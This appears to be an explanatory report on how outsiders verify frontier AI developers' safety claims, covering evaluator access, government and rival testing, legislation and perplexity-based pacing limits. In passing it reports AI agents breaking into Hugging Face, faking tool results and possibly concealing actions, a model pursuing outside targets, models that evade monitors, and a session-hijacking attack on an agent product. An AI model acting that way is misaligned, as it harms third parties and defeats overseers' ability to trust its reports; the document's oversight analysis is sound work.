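### A vague claim and a precise one

OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.5 that it was releasing the model with "our strongest set of safeguards to date". "Strongest" could mean the most numerous, the ones that take experts longest to defeat, or the ones that block the largest share of attacks. Because OpenAI could choose among these meanings, no single test result could prove the claim wrong.

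OpenAI made a much more precise claim in an earlier system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without the other safeguards around the model, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs. The company based the estimate on the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

This claim could be false, but an outsider would struggle to show it. Repeating the measurement would require OpenAI's private conversations and its method of deciding what counts as harassment. If the claim is true, a critic who sent the model 10,000 requests would expect about five violations. If the critic found 50, OpenAI could reply that the requests were unlike those of ordinary users.

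The decimals also make the estimate look more certain than it can be. If OpenAI had counted violations in a random sample, it would have needed about 470 million outputs to reduce the standard error to the size of the last digit.

Reporting standards are meant to supply the missing details. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, covers how testers built and scored a test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and what baseline they used. Following it would make a developer's mistakes easier to find, but the developer could still report a badly run test, so someone else has to examine the model too.

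### What evaluators get to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed what developers and evaluators had published about outside access to models. Outside evaluators often got only black-box access, so they could send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning, but could not examine its internal workings. They often had days instead of weeks to test a model. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

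Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: requests and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial, such as the developer's own test results | A significant jump in capability |
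| AL3 | White-box: all internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. Evaluators who can train the model further may bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. If they also know which tests the developer ran, they can look for gaps. More time also helps prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and fix their own mistakes.

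Developers have some reason to refuse, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks as other industries do with auditors, for example with temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. That seems right for most secrets, but a longer evaluation would still have a commercial cost if it delayed a release, as it may.

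### Government testers

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Both agencies can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hacking that private evaluators lack.

In 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack that took over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. It had unusually deep access, including to models without the usual refusals and to the reasoning of an automated safety monitor.

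These checks led to repairs, so they probably made the products safer. They did less to inform the public, because people learned of the findings largely from OpenAI's own description. AISI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra went after outside targets is a better example of a public check, because it cast doubt on the reassuring result of OpenAI's trap test.

Government testers can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission, so its developer cannot block or weaken the assessment. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later. CAISI measured the model's capabilities and also found that the model's safeguards let it help build software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The safeguards seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight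 models, though users who host the model themselves can bypass them.

### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each company gave the other access through its usual API, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

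Each company reported findings that were awkward for the other. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, though o3 behaved better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. As a result, they gave fewer wrong answers than OpenAI's models but were less useful.

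A rival has the skill to run difficult tests and little reason to be lenient. But it may have developed its tests around the faults of its own models, which could make the other company's models look better or worse than they are. All these models had already been released, so the exercise could not affect the decision to release them. It showed that competitors can test each other's models without sharing their weights, but either company could decline to take part again.

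### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack in much more depth, and the terms of their investigation are public. On July 29, 2026, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models were involved, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed.

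METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. The three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not question the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. To limit the effect of such cuts, METR included a statement on whether the report disclosed all the important ones. METR said it did. The report discloses one notable cut, about how the main model was trained and used.

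That cut matters more because the agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so readers can learn in detail what the agents did but not why this model was so persistent. METR and Redwood Research said the scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's own report before its publication and could not vouch for it.

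The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. To check the larger set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

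The extra visits also corrected misunderstandings. METR had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days, the report would have been based on a fifth of the transcripts and contained at least one basic error.

Even so, the investigators had to trust tools and records that might have misled them. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

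METR also depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions, which corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Reviewing a company's own assessment

An outsider can also check a developer's reasoning without repeating its tests. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

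Outside reviewers can catch a weak inference or an overlooked danger, but they are less likely to catch bad data unless they can also see the underlying records. In the third version of its safety framework, Anthropic promises that in certain circumstances outside reviewers will review its risk reports with few or no redactions.

The public still has to take the reviewer's word for what the redacted passages contain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode suspected the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic held measurements of training progress that the company had not published. He had no inside information, and readers of the public version could not check.

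People outside the developer carry out some checks. Garrity could audit Project Glasswing because Anthropic had published its ledger of software flaws online. AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed its hacking ability.

### Models without a system card of their own

Outside readers can find omissions in what a company publishes. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of potentially dangerous work, and that nobody outside OpenAI could find a safety test of it.

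While running a biology benchmark, outside researchers accidentally spent $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the score was noticeably higher. They looked for OpenAI's own safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro to compare, but found none.

Readers soon pointed out that Pro was probably not a separate model. It seems to run the Thinking model several times on the same problem and select the best answer. Mahajan and the co-author accepted this and added a correction, which also noted that the gap went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that others had already complained about it. Their title is too strong, because OpenAI had tested the underlying model and may have tested Pro privately.

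A weaker version of the complaint still holds. The risk of misuse depends on what the whole system can do, and OpenAI sold Pro as the more capable version. OpenAI had recognised this with GPT-5, when it tested the Pro version on biology because the standard version was already close to the High threshold. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI explained that it treats the standard model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately where the extra computing could materially change the risk. Outsiders can at least see that rule, although OpenAI decides when it applies.

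By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a card for GPT-6 Cyber and addenda for variants such as GPT-6.1 Terra, which makes it easier to notice when a model is missing. Mahajan and the co-author also suggested that a team of one to three people, independent of the companies, could run a standard set of tests on every major model as soon as it goes on sale. The results would come too late to stop a release, and the product's filters might hide some of a model's abilities, but nobody could choose which models to leave out.

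### What the law requires

Until recently, no law required developers to publish anything about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, although the law does not require developers to involve any.

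SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Because the ban applies most easily to claims that are specific enough to be false, a cautious lawyer may advise a company to write "our strongest safeguards" instead of a number.

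In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards were meant for models that could also act independently for long periods, and it had no evidence that this one could. The Midas Project was able to compare OpenAI's promise with its release, as SB 53 was meant to allow, but OpenAI had written the disputed rule and could also decide how to interpret it.

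The European Union goes further on outside evaluation. Developers can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Companies that sign the safety part of the code must report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office and generally use independent evaluators. They can skip independent evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties with fines.

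The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice. It distinguishes between "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to match. If regulators accepted that reading, black-box access would meet only the lowest standard. They don't have to accept it, and until they decide, a developer can argue that a few days of black-box testing is enough.

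The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The commitments include independent audits and protections against models accessing systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

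The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can demand evidence that companies would rather not give. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

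METR could only ask OpenAI for data, but the FTC can go to court if a company refuses to provide it. However, the FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, a narrower question than whether a model is safe. American courts also generally tolerate vague boasts, on the theory that no reasonable customer relies on them. A company is therefore easier to hold to account if it has published a specific failure rate rather than a slogan, or if it has promised audits.

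### The argument over perplexity

Checking would be easier if all developers reported the same number. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = exp(loss)

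Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two tokens, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success.

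Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He also published OpenAI's figures, while acknowledging that they would help competitors see where the company stood.

Within two days of OpenAI publishing its figures, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those for 13 models to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They needed no special access to do this, but they could not verify the measurements because OpenAI had used a private sample of its own code. Mowshowitz relays a suspicion, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He also notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small.

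On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's curve and three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His strongest objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with a combined capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, made the same point with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal but whose scores were 22 points apart.

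Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the limit by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in method.

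Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so two models with the same total loss on a passage can have different average losses per token. If the total loss is 100, a model that divides the passage into 50 tokens averages 2.0 per token, while one that divides it into 40 averages 2.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set, which would also keep developers from choosing their own text.

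Even with such adjustments, loss would not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Ivanov estimated this gap for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

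Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer than loss to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to calculate and would be harder for outsiders to check. Capability scores depend on elicitation, a model that can evade monitors might hide that ability, and only the company can see how much faster its researchers work.

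Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a first step, because a flawed standard can be improved and flagrant cheating would probably be discovered. But Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit. Larsen and colleagues think a credible judge would need technical auditors who could read a company's training methods and data, and perhaps train its models further to bring out hidden abilities. METR did not get this kind of access even after OpenAI's models had broken into another company.
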